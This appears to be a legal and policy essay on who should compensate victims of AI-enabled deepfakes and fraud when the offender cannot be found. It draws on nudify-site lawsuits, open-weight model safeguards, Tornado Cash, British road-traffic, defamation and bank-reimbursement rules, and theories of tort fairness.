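xAI, the developer of Grok, has access to its users' accounts and could have helped police more than it apparently did. Oregon's complaint says that xAI had sent a national clearinghouse more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025, but that fewer than 13,500 of them (under 10%) were initially actionable. According to the complaint, the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

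A model's host can identify some users. In July 2026 xAI sued a man, alleging that he used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material but lets them decide most of what a report contains. A modest reform would require them to include the account and connection details they already hold. This would not help adult victims, because the reporting duty does not cover images of them.

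### San Francisco and the "nudify" websites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that exist mainly to digitally undress people in photographs. He later said that victims had almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to work out which site made an image (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The city avoided this problem by suing over the sites themselves instead of particular images.

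Many of the operators had hidden their identities. *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* (Pena, 2025) reports that investigators traced some of them partly through search and payment companies. The city added names to its complaint in March 2025.

According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), Briver, a New Mexico company, agreed to pay the city $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. Richard Tang, whom Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* describes as the developer of Deepnude, also settled, although he had claimed protection under Section 230 and free-speech law.

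The city had less success with operators abroad. In February 2026 it expected default judgments against Itai Tech, a British company, and two Estonian companies, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, but the judgments may be hard to collect. It was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu with the lawsuit.

Even so, 11 of the original sites had shut down in California, though some may still have been available elsewhere. Some domain registrars, the companies through which people register web addresses, had agreed to help. An operator can open another site, but the city could restrict access to a site without bringing its owner to court.

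In July 2026 Chiu wrote to Apple and Google about 13 face-swapping and nudify apps and gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). He argued that hosting the apps, processing payments and taking a commission amounted to aiding and abetting, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026).

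Apple and Google are easy to sue and can pay damages. They also review apps before listing them, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) had described a nonprofit's findings about such apps three months earlier. Their defence is probably strongest for the face-swapping apps, because people use many of them for harmless jokes.

### Seizures and bans

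Prosecutors can also seize a website's address. The companies that manage .com and several other endings are American, so a US court can order them to redirect an address no matter where the site's operator lives. In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 domains that sold deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people, after one victim complained. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that they had charged nobody. The district attorney acknowledged that many more sites were operating and suggested starting with the companies that host them.

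Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned the sale or supply of AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and of systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. The ban also covers companies outside the EU that serve people there, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews.

Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries when the ban began. Given an AI-generated picture of a woman, eight of the ten removed clothing, and six undressed her fully without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box in which users confirmed that they had consent. The test came too early to measure enforcement, but it shows that most of these operators had not complied voluntarily.

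Broad bans can also cover lawful tools. xAI has challenged Minnesota's nudification ban under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026) says people should shun nudify apps but thinks the law is badly drafted and probably unconstitutional. A narrower law could focus on what an app advertises or what its operator knows, but an operator could then change the advertising and keep the function.

### Removing an image without finding the uploader

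The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such images, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim doesn't have to know who uploaded the image or which model made it.

If a platform misses the deadline, she can report it to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The commission can seek penalties, but the removal duty doesn't give her a right to sue. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites as soon as the duty took effect. The letters are evidence that the agency was paying attention, but not that platforms now meet the deadline.

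Removal could have made a difference on X, where nearly 30 per cent of the child images in the Grok study were still public at least a week after researchers identified them. But removal can't undo the harm done in the first two days, and the law doesn't cover email or images stored on a phone. The law also doesn't stop an app from making the image, because an app that simply returns a picture to its user is not a forum for users' content. A foreign site with no American business may ignore a removal request.

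The law also gives platforms a reason to remove too much, because it penalises them for missing a valid request but protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith. Someone could use a false request to remove embarrassing but genuine news pictures. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by penalising false requests and letting uploaders object. The image could stay down while the platform considers the objection.

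### What a publisher of open weights can still do

Open-weight models make many of these sites possible. San Francisco's lawyers said operators had used Stable Diffusion, an image model anyone can download, to make several of the deepfakes in their case, according to SFist (2024). The city also complained that people had trained open-source models further on pornography and child sexual abuse material.

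Precautions added to later versions of a model have limited effect when people can still use earlier ones. Stability AI filtered most sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but many users disliked the result and kept using version 1.5. A court order to withdraw an old version would have the same weakness, because people could keep using copies they had already downloaded. A licence that forbids abuse is little better, since the publisher can't enforce it against someone it can't identify.

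The useful precautions therefore come before release. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. It can also try to retrain the finished model for harmful purposes, as a criminal might, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025. Or the developer can offer the model as a hosted service first, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

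Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which could matter if an attack needs every step to work. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent. The new model gained 48 points with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

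Filtering may be more effective for specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models without material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were also far smaller than Kimi, so the result may not carry over to a model of its size.

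A negligence claim against a publisher would therefore mostly concern what it did before release. A court could ask whether the publisher tested for obvious misuse and considered keeping the weights private, but asking why it didn't ban the offender would make little sense.

The EU's Product Liability Directive largely exempts non-commercial publishers of free and open-source software and holds companies liable for the products they build from it. If an app maker puts a free model into a commercial app, it can be liable for a defect in the model, while the volunteers who published the model are not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company like Moonshot, which publishes weights but also has a business to promote. A licence that restricts how people use the model may also mean that it doesn't count as free and open-source software under the directive.

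### Would the offender have managed without it?

Publishers often make the marginal-risk argument that their model adds little harm because criminals already have similar tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that most research on the dangers of open models had not properly compared them with existing tools. Open weights also have benefits that hosted models can't easily match. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and outside researchers can examine how the model works.

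The argument is weaker for sexual deepfakes. Virginia says most major developers designed their products to refuse to make sexual images, so a newly published model should be compared with the few tools that will make them. Publishing a model that makes them easily could add a lot of harm, even if many better image models are available.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose ten publishers release models one after another, each increasing the possible harm by 5 per cent over the last. Each publisher can truthfully say that it added very little, but after the tenth release the possible harm is 63 per cent higher. Each new model should therefore be compared with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival. Comparison with a fixed starting point would be a sensible basis for regulation, but a poor one for making the tenth publisher compensate a particular victim, who might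 have suffered the same harm if the perpetrator had used the ninth model.

### Tornado Cash and the liability of toolmakers

The prosecution of Roman Storm is the closest major test of whether someone can be punished for publishing a tool that criminals use. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Users put coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they made a deposit but not which one, so investigators struggle to trace the money. The service runs on the Ethereum network, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop its core programs, which left them in much the same position as a publisher of open weights.

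American prosecutors charged Storm in 2023, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $1 billion through Tornado Cash, including hundreds of millions for North Korea's Lazarus group. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. By spring 2026 prosecutors had asked for an October retrial on those two counts, and Storm had asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

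The conviction has little direct bearing on AI, because publishing a model doesn't require a money-transmitting licence. The laundering charge is more relevant, because it raises the question of whether a person who knows that criminals use his tool, and continues to support it, is taking part in their crime. Even for that charge, prosecutors relied on more than the published code, citing the website that Storm and his partners kept running, the money they expected to make and their failure to add effective controls.

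Other courts have reached different conclusions about the same software. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced another of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. It held him responsible for a design that did nothing to stop criminals from using the software, and he appealed. That November, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the unchangeable programs, because nobody could own or control them.

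Bitcoin Fog was an easier case because its operator took customers' coins and mixed them himself. An appeals court has upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The operator of an AI nudify site resembles Sterlingov much more than the publisher of a general image model does.

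The American cases suggest that a publisher is safest from prosecution if it releases its weights and has no further involvement with them. Running a popular website for the model gives the publisher more control over misuse, but also gives prosecutors more to use against it. Criminal law, like strict liability, could therefore reward publishers for giving up control, unless courts also judge the decision to release the weights.

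## Existing rules that make others pay when the wrongdoer is unknown

A publisher of open weights may reduce its legal risk by not keeping track of who uses its model. British road traffic law, by contrast, penalises people who can't say who was driving their car, unless they have a good excuse. Lawmakers have also had to decide who is liable for anonymous comments and bank fraud, so there is some experience of how such rules work.

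### Drivers nobody can name

Section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets police require a vehicle's keeper, usually the person who registered it, to name a driver they suspect of an offence. When a speed camera photographs a car, police look up the number plate and write to the keeper, who has 28 days to reply. If the keeper doesn't name the driver, a court can fine the keeper up to £1,000 and put six penalty points on their licence.

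The keeper has a defence if he didn't know who was driving and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence. A company that uses this defence must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that this was reasonable, which a car hire firm would find very hard to do.

Keepers have complained that the duty can force them to incriminate themselves. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument in 2007, partly because people who choose to keep a car accept the rules that come with it. A guilty driver may still prefer the penalty for silence to the penalty for what he did. Parliament made silence less attractive in 2007 by doubling the penalty points for it from three to six.

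The developer of a hosted model resembles the hire firm because it holds the account records. If it had a duty to name the user, it would have to justify missing records, which would weaken its incentive to keep fewer of them. But police can use section 172 only because the camera recorded a plate. Most AI-generated material carries nothing equivalent to a plate, so police often wouldn't know which developer to ask. The offender might also have used someone else's account with a stolen key, and a downloaded model has no keeper.

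Section 172 helps the police but doesn't compensate anyone. If nobody saw the plate, an injured pedestrian can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which British insurers set up in 1946. Every company that sells compulsory motor insurance must belong to the bureau and help fund it, and insurers pass the cost on to motorists through higher premiums.

The claimant must show that the untraced driver was probably at fault. The bureau can raise any argument the driver could have raised, for example that the pedestrian stepped into the road without looking. The agreement with the government that has governed these claims since 2017 requires the bureau to pay for damaged property only if the accident also caused a significant injury, because people could otherwise invent a driver to claim for any damage.

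The bureau receives more than 20,000 claims a year from victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, so a scheme can compensate victims on a large scale even when the wrongdoer can't be found or can't pay. The scheme probably does little to deter hit-and-run driving, because the insurers who pay for it can't stop a driver from fleeing.

A levy on developers could finance a similar fund for AI crime. Victims wouldn't have to prove which model the offender used, but they would still have to prove that he used one. A pedestrian's injuries usually make it obvious that a vehicle hit her, but a fraudulent email may look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The fund would have to investigate whether each fraud involved AI, or else pay for all fraud and charge developers for many crimes that didn't.

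### Anonymous comments

In England and Wales, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defence if someone else posted the defamatory statement. The operator can lose the defence if the claimant couldn't identify the author, sent a proper notice of complaint, and didn't get the response the regulations require. The claimant counts as able to identify the author only if the claimant has enough information to sue the author.

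Suppose a pseudonymous user of a review site accuses a builder of theft, and the builder complains to the site. The site has 48 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, to forward the complaint to the user, who then has five days to reply. If the user doesn't reply, the site must remove the post within another 48 hours to keep its defence to a defamation claim. If he wants the post to stay up, he must give the site his name and postal address, but he can refuse to let the site share them with the builder. The site then keeps its defence, and the builder has to ask a court to order the site to identify the user.

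An operator can also lose the defence by acting with malice, but not merely by moderating comments. If moderation alone removed the defence, operators would have a reason not to moderate.

Few reported cases have depended on section 5, perhaps because the procedure settles disputes before they reach court, or because many sites delete a post when someone complains. The section also helps a claimant only when the author can't be identified. If the builder knows the author's name and address but the author lives in a country that won't enforce an English judgment, the site can keep its defence and the builder may collect nothing.

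An AI developer couldn't follow the same procedure, because it can't remove an image that the user has already saved. Parliament could still similarly protect developers that can identify their users. This would encourage developers to check identities, but all their lawful users would lose some privacy. The original procedure would suit a service that both makes and displays images, as Grok did on X, because the company could remove the image or put the victim in touch with the person who requested it.

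The European Court of Human Rights considered a harsher rule in *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015). Delfi ran one of Estonia's largest news sites. In January 2006 it published an article about a ferry company, and readers posted 185 comments, about 20 of which threatened or abused the company's main shareholder. His lawyers complained roughly six weeks later, and Delfi deleted the comments the same day. The Estonian courts still held Delfi liable and ordered it to pay him the equivalent of €320.

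The court found, by 15 votes to two, that this did not violate Delfi's freedom of expression. It considered, among other factors, whether the shareholder could realistically have sued the commenters instead. Readers didn't have to register, Delfi had no reliable way of identifying them, and it was uncertain whether anyone else could. The court also relied on Delfi's control over the comments, its commercial interest in attracting them, and their content, which was clearly unlawful hate speech or incitement to violence. Delfi could have avoided liability by removing the comments without delay and without waiting for a complaint.

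The two dissenting judges warned that such liability would lead companies to censor lawful comments. The next year, in a case against Hungary, the court ruled that liability for comments that were vulgar but not hate speech violated freedom of expression. So an author's anonymity doesn't by itself justify making the site pay.

By the time of the 2015 judgment, Delfi had hired moderators, and the number of comments on its site had continued to grow, most of them still anonymous. This is some evidence that a service can survive liability, but it comes from one company that had to pay very little.

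Some of the features that counted against Delfi also apply to the developer of a hosted model, which runs a commercial service, has control over what the model produces and may have users who cannot be traced. But the comments on Delfi's site were obviously unlawful, so the judgment would support liability for sexual images of named people much better than for fraudulent emails that look routine.

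### How Britain makes banks repay fraud victims

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending money, for example by impersonating a relative or a finance director. In 2023, Parliament required the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make payment firms reimburse victims, and the firms' duty took effect on 7 October 2024.

The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains the procedure. Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to transfer £10,000. The father tells his bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours and normally has five business days to settle the claim. His bank can deduct up to £100, so it pays him at least £9,900. It then collects half, £4,950, from the receiving bank.

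The father doesn't have to identify the fraudster, prove that the voice was synthetic or show that either bank was careless. The PSR made receiving firms pay half of the refund because they provide the accounts that fraudsters use. Before the rule, they generally paid nothing, even if the victim's own bank gave one.

A bank can refuse to pay a customer who is committing fraud or was grossly negligent, meaning he showed a "significant degree of carelessness". Ignoring a specific warning about the payment or failing to report the scam promptly could count as gross negligence. The bank has to prove the negligence, and it can't use this defence against a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the scam. It can also reject a claim made more than 13 months after the last payment.

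A firm must pay up to £85,000 per claim. The PSR first proposed £415,000, according to Payment Expert's *PSR drops APP fraud reimbursement cap to £85,000* (2024). It chose the lower figure after considering factors including concerns about firms' solvency and investor confidence, according to its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024). The PSR expected the cap to cover 99.8 per cent of scams in full, but only 90 per cent of the money lost.

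The rule protects only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so it would not cover a British company of Arup's size. It also excludes payments abroad and payments through a cryptocurrency exchange. If the fraudster had persuaded the father to buy bitcoin, his bank would not have had to refund him. The consumer group Which? points out that the rule also excludes transfers between two accounts at the same bank.

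### How much victims get back

The share of money that victims recover depends on which losses are counted. The PSR (2026) reports that firms repaid 88 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims in the first 18 months. But firms decide which claims are reimbursable, subject to appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. Some of the others were ordinary disputes with a seller.

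Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of all confirmed scams over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. This broader measure includes many scams that the rule doesn't cover.

Data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, also includes international payments and larger companies. Seers reported for Reuters that banks returned £354.3 million, or about 61 per cent, of the £576.4 million that customers lost to APP fraud in 2025.

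The rule added only 11 percentage points on Frontier's measure because many banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members repaid 68 per cent of their customers' losses, compared with 17 per cent at other firms, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee. Refunds still range from 21 to 94 per cent of losses across firms, partly because firms record their data differently.

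Most claims are small. Firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, an average of about £1,050 per reimbursable claim. Few people would sue over a sum like that, even if they knew whom to sue. Sending firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of these claims, so most of the money comes from the firms rather than the fraudsters.

### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Frontier Economics found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower in the first year of the rule than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The value of scams per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116. But according to UK Finance, authorised push payment (APP) losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025.

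Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance counts claims when firms close them. The difference matters most for investment scams, which victims take up to 18 months on average to report. Many claims that firms closed in 2025 therefore involved payments made before the rule. To compare periods fairly, Frontier counted only scams that victims had reported within six months, but this leaves out many investment scams. UK Finance objects that transaction dates alone give an incomplete picture of fraud.

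The fall that Frontier measured, in data ending in September 2025, may not have lasted. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by another 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier, and the number of cases by 25 per cent. Late reports of old scams are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because about 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, which buyers usually notice when the goods don't arrive. Some of it may involve payments that the rule doesn't cover.

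It is also hard to show that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to all firms at once and there was no comparison group. Frontier's best statistical evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been most common, which had the most to lose. At the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments, that rate fell by 52 to 94 per cent. At the five with the lowest rates, it fell by at most 23 per cent, and at some it didn't fall at all.

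This pattern has other possible explanations. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next, whatever the law, and some of these firms had weak controls they might have improved anyway. Banks also extended a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, although the largest had been using it since 2020.

Interviews provide more direct evidence. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary code told Frontier that the rule led to a review by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls. These included software to detect suspicious payments and a way to hold them before release. Firms that already gave refunds said the rule sped up work they had planned, especially on accounts that receive stolen money. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that the rule reduced the fraud it covered in the first year,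 but not that it caused the whole 21 per cent fall.

### Careless customers

Before the rule, many firms warned that customers would take less care if they expected a refund, according to the PSR's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). Heaton raised the same objection to repaying companies that fall for impersonators. There is little sign so far that customers have become less careful. The PSR reports that firms rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that the percentage was lower in the last two quarters than at any earlier time since the rule began.

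The rejection rate is a weak measure of carelessness, though, because firms told Frontier that gross negligence was hard to establish even when they thought a customer had been careless. Also, a refund rule can make customers careless only if they know about it, and in a January 2025 survey only 24 per cent of consumers did. The first year's results therefore don't settle what would happen if most people expected a refund. They are even weaker evidence about large companies, which the rule doesn't cover and which know their legal rights much better.

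### What the rule cost and where fraudsters went

Higher refund rates didn't raise the total firms repaid, because there was less fraud to refund. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Most firms could absorb the cost, but refunds at one rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of its revenue.

Some fraudsters seem to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Losses from scams through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already increasing before the rule, and Frontier's main figures include many of these scams.

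The table shows how Frontier's estimate changes if the rule caused the entire increase in international scams.

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scams | +73 |
| Further fall, if scams that take longer to report fell equally | +18 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| Increase in international scams | −39 |
| Net result | −4 to +8 |

On these assumptions, about 43 per cent of the total £91 million fall would reflect a shift abroad rather than a real reduction. This estimate is more informative than an invented figure for how many offenders switch when one route closes, but it concerns payment routes, not AI models, and nobody knows how much of the international increase the rule caused.

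Frontier thinks the true net benefit is probably positive, because online payments and AI would otherwise have made fraud grow. That is plausible, but Frontier couldn't measure how much fraud would have grown. The case for the rule is much stronger as compensation than as crime reduction. Even if the rule prevented no fraud, it still shifted losses from victims to firms that can spread them among their customers.

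### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

In June 2026 Seers described the UK as the only country that requires firms to reimburse victims of APP fraud. Most other schemes make a company pay only when it has failed to do something, or cover a narrower range of scams.

| Scheme | Who may have to pay | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving firms, half each | The customer was deceived into paying |
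| Singapore | The bank first, then the telecoms company | A breach of a listed duty in a phishing case |
| Australia | A bank, telecoms company or digital platform | A breach of its duties to prevent and respond to scams |
| EU | The customer's bank, which can sometimes recover the money from a platform | A fraudster posed as the bank, or the bank lacked required fraud controls |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework began in December 2024. It covers people who enter their login details on a fake website and lose money in transactions they didn't approve. The bank's duties include imposing a 12-hour wait on risky transactions after someone activates a new security token, and sending alerts about outgoing payments. Telecoms companies must filter text messages with malicious links. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the telecoms company failed,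 that company pays, and if neither failed, the victim bears the loss.

Singapore's framework would not help the father in the British example, because he approved the transfer himself. It also gives banks less reason than the British rule does to develop new precautions, since a bank that has completed the list owes nothing. But banks know in advance what they have to do, and careful firms don't pay for crimes they couldn't prevent. Because the framework covers a narrow set of cases, Singapore's results can't be compared directly with Britain's.

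Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It can require social media companies and other platforms to share in compensating victims, and companies that break the rules also face large civil penalties. But victims have to show that a company failed in its duties, often with much less information than the company has. A free complaints body will hear these disputes, which should help victims. The government was still consulting on the detailed codes at the end of 2025, so it is too early to judge the results.

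In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. If a fraudster posed as a customer's bank, the bank would have to refund the customer in full, provided he reported the fraud to the police and the bank and wasn't grossly negligent. If the fraudster posed as the customer's daughter instead, he could get a refund only under the rule that makes banks liable for missing fraud controls. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it would have to repay the bank that refunded the victim. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year, so its results aren't known yet.

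### Why the British rule would be hard to apply to developers

A bank sees the amount of the transfer and can identify both accounts. The victim is its customer, so it can phone him before releasing the money. If the bank refuses a claim, both sides can examine the same payment record.

The developer of a model that wrote a fraudulent email usually doesn't know whether anyone sent it, who received it or whether that person lost money. The developer could refuse the request or close the account, but it couldn't warn the recipient or stop the transfer. It would learn of a loss only if somebody told it, perhaps months after it had deleted the prompts.

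If Parliament made developers contribute to every refund in which the fraudster had used AI, banks would have a reason to say that AI was involved, because they could recover part of the refund. The father might not know whether the voice was synthetic, and a developer would struggle to prove that its model hadn't produced it. The existing split between banks avoids this dispute because the account number shows which bank received the money.

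Social media platforms are easier to include than developers, because victims often remember where they met the fraudster. According to Business Quarter, 58 per cent of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16 per cent through telecoms networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants these companies to help pay for fraud prevention. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also asks Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose the strongest duties on the largest platforms. The banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but they are right that the current rule gives platforms no financial reason to remove a scam advert.

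The PSR says it will publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rule for December. The data could help divide costs among platforms, but it wouldn't show which model wrote the advert.

The EU's approach to platforms would be easier to adapt. A developer would be liable only if a bank told it that a particular account was being used for fraud and it left the account open. It could then owe the bank for later refunds. But the bank could seldom give such a warning, because its records show where the money went, not which AI account the fraudster used.

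## Is it fair to charge someone for a stranger's crime?

Under the British refund rule, a bank that took every sensible precaution can still owe half of a customer's loss. A developer is further from the fraud, so it would have stronger grounds to object to such a rule. Charging developers might be unfair even if it reduced crime.

### Testing the objection

The case against charging a careful developer has three premises:

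1. People should pay for their own wrongs, not for other people's.
2. A developer that takes reasonable care does nothing wrong.
3. The offender's disappearance doesn't change that.

a16z, in *a guide to crafting a liability regime*, makes a related complaint about lawsuits that could punish the makers of general-purpose AI tools for what their users did. It argues that the legal system "is capable of assigning liability to the responsible party". a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the outcome. Its argument also assumes that somebody can find the responsible party. When nobody can, a rule that only the user pays means in practice that the victim pays.

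A criminal's disappearance does not seem to make a careful developer careless. Suppose two developers have identical safeguards, and a different fraudster gets past each of them. Police catch one fraudster, but the other vanishes. The developers behaved the same way, so either both did wrong or neither did. The exception is a developer that helped the offender disappear, for example by selling access without asking who was buying.

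*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that proposals such as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, rely on negligence. A careful developer would owe nothing under them, so the fairness objection applies to strict liability, which can make a developer pay even if it was careful.

People can owe money without having been careless. In a 1910 Minnesota case that Fletcher discusses in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolish, but still made the shipowner pay because the captain had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The case is only a partial precedent for AI, because the damage didn't result from a stranger's crime.

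The first premise is ambiguous. Almost everyone agrees that people should pay for their own wrongs, but the objection requires that they pay only for those. Neither the law nor everyday morality has that limit. Employers pay for harm their employees do at work, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, as Lawfare explains. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) thinks that parents whose children break a neighbour's window should pay for it even when no law requires them to.

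A defender of the objection can reply that these people all have a special connection to the harm. The employee was working for the employer, the manufacturer made the defective part, and the children are in their parents' care. Voyiakis, a legal scholar, considers it indisputable that the law can make someone repair a harm only if the harm is appropriately connected to what that person did. The disagreement is about whether supplying the tool is a sufficient connection.

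### Risks that run in one direction

Fletcher thinks a victim is entitled to compensation when the defendant exposed her to a non-reciprocal risk, one greater than, and different in kind from, any risk she imposed on the defendant. Two pilots flying near each other create the same danger for one another, so a pilot should have to pay for a collision only if he or she flew carelessly. A homeowner creates no danger for the planes overhead, so if one falls on her house, the plane's owner should pay even if the pilot was careful.

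Fletcher argues that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. We all have to accept the ordinary risks of living among other people, but nobody should have to bear extra ones without compensation, even when the activity that creates them is useful. Society can allow the activity to continue, provided that those who run it pay the people it injures.

A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake is in much the same position as the homeowner, since she exposes the developer of the image model to no comparable risk. Fletcher used similar reasoning to explain why carmakers should compensate bystanders injured by defective cars, even though all drivers would then pay more for their cars. Likewise, users of image models would pay a little more so that the people in the deepfakes could receive some compensation.

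The analogy is weakest on who creates the risk, because the pilot flies the plane himself, whereas the developer makes a tool that someone else decides to misuse. A defendant can still be liable when another person was at fault. In *Rylands*, a nineteenth-century English case, careless contractors built a reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine. The landowner was not legally responsible for the contractors' carelessness, but he had to pay because he had brought the water there. However, contractors hired by a landowner are very different from a criminal who lied to get an account.

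Fletcher also accepts some excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. When blasting in Utah frightened mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, the company responsible didn't have to pay, because it could not have expected this. Developers can't claim such ignorance about fraud or sexual images, which appear in their own reports on misuse, though a developer might claim it about a completely new kind of crime. Fletcher would then excuse the developer without denying the victim's right to compensation. He suggests that such victims might have priority in a social insurance scheme.

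Comparing risks requires a lot of judgement, as Fletcher admits. The risks from a neighbour's dog and a neighbour's cat presumably cancel out, but it's less clear that those from a car and a bicycle do. With AI, the answer depends heavily on how we describe the risk. Developers impose almost all of the risk from "deepfake software" on other people, but most of us contribute to the risk from "things that criminals can misuse", which include telephones and kitchen knives.

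Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the theory altogether. He argues that it matters more how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. This approach seems better suited to AI cases. Arup and the woman in the deepfake both faced a non-reciprocal risk, but Arup could have prevented its loss with a phone call, while she could have done almost nothing.

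### Crime as a cost of doing business

In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) bases his argument on who profits from an activity. Enterprise liability is the principle that a business should bear the cost of the accidents characteristic of its activity, even if it wasn't careless, and spread that cost among the people who benefit. In his view, a business may reasonably take a risk that is worth taking, but it acts unreasonably if it then leaves the injured person to bear the cost.

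His main example involves a Coast Guard seaman named Lane, who came back drunk from shore leave in March 1963 to his ship, which was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. For no reason anyone could discover, he turned three large wheels that controlled the drydock's tanks. The drydock flooded, and the ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. The drydock's owner sued the government as Lane's employer and won.

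The appeal judge, Henry Friendly, doubted that making the government pay would prevent accidents, since the drydock's owner could have fitted locks to the valves. He held the government liable anyway because damage by drunken sailors was "characteristic" of running ships. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have been liable, because the risk of a drunk customer burning down a bar has nothing particular to do with ships.

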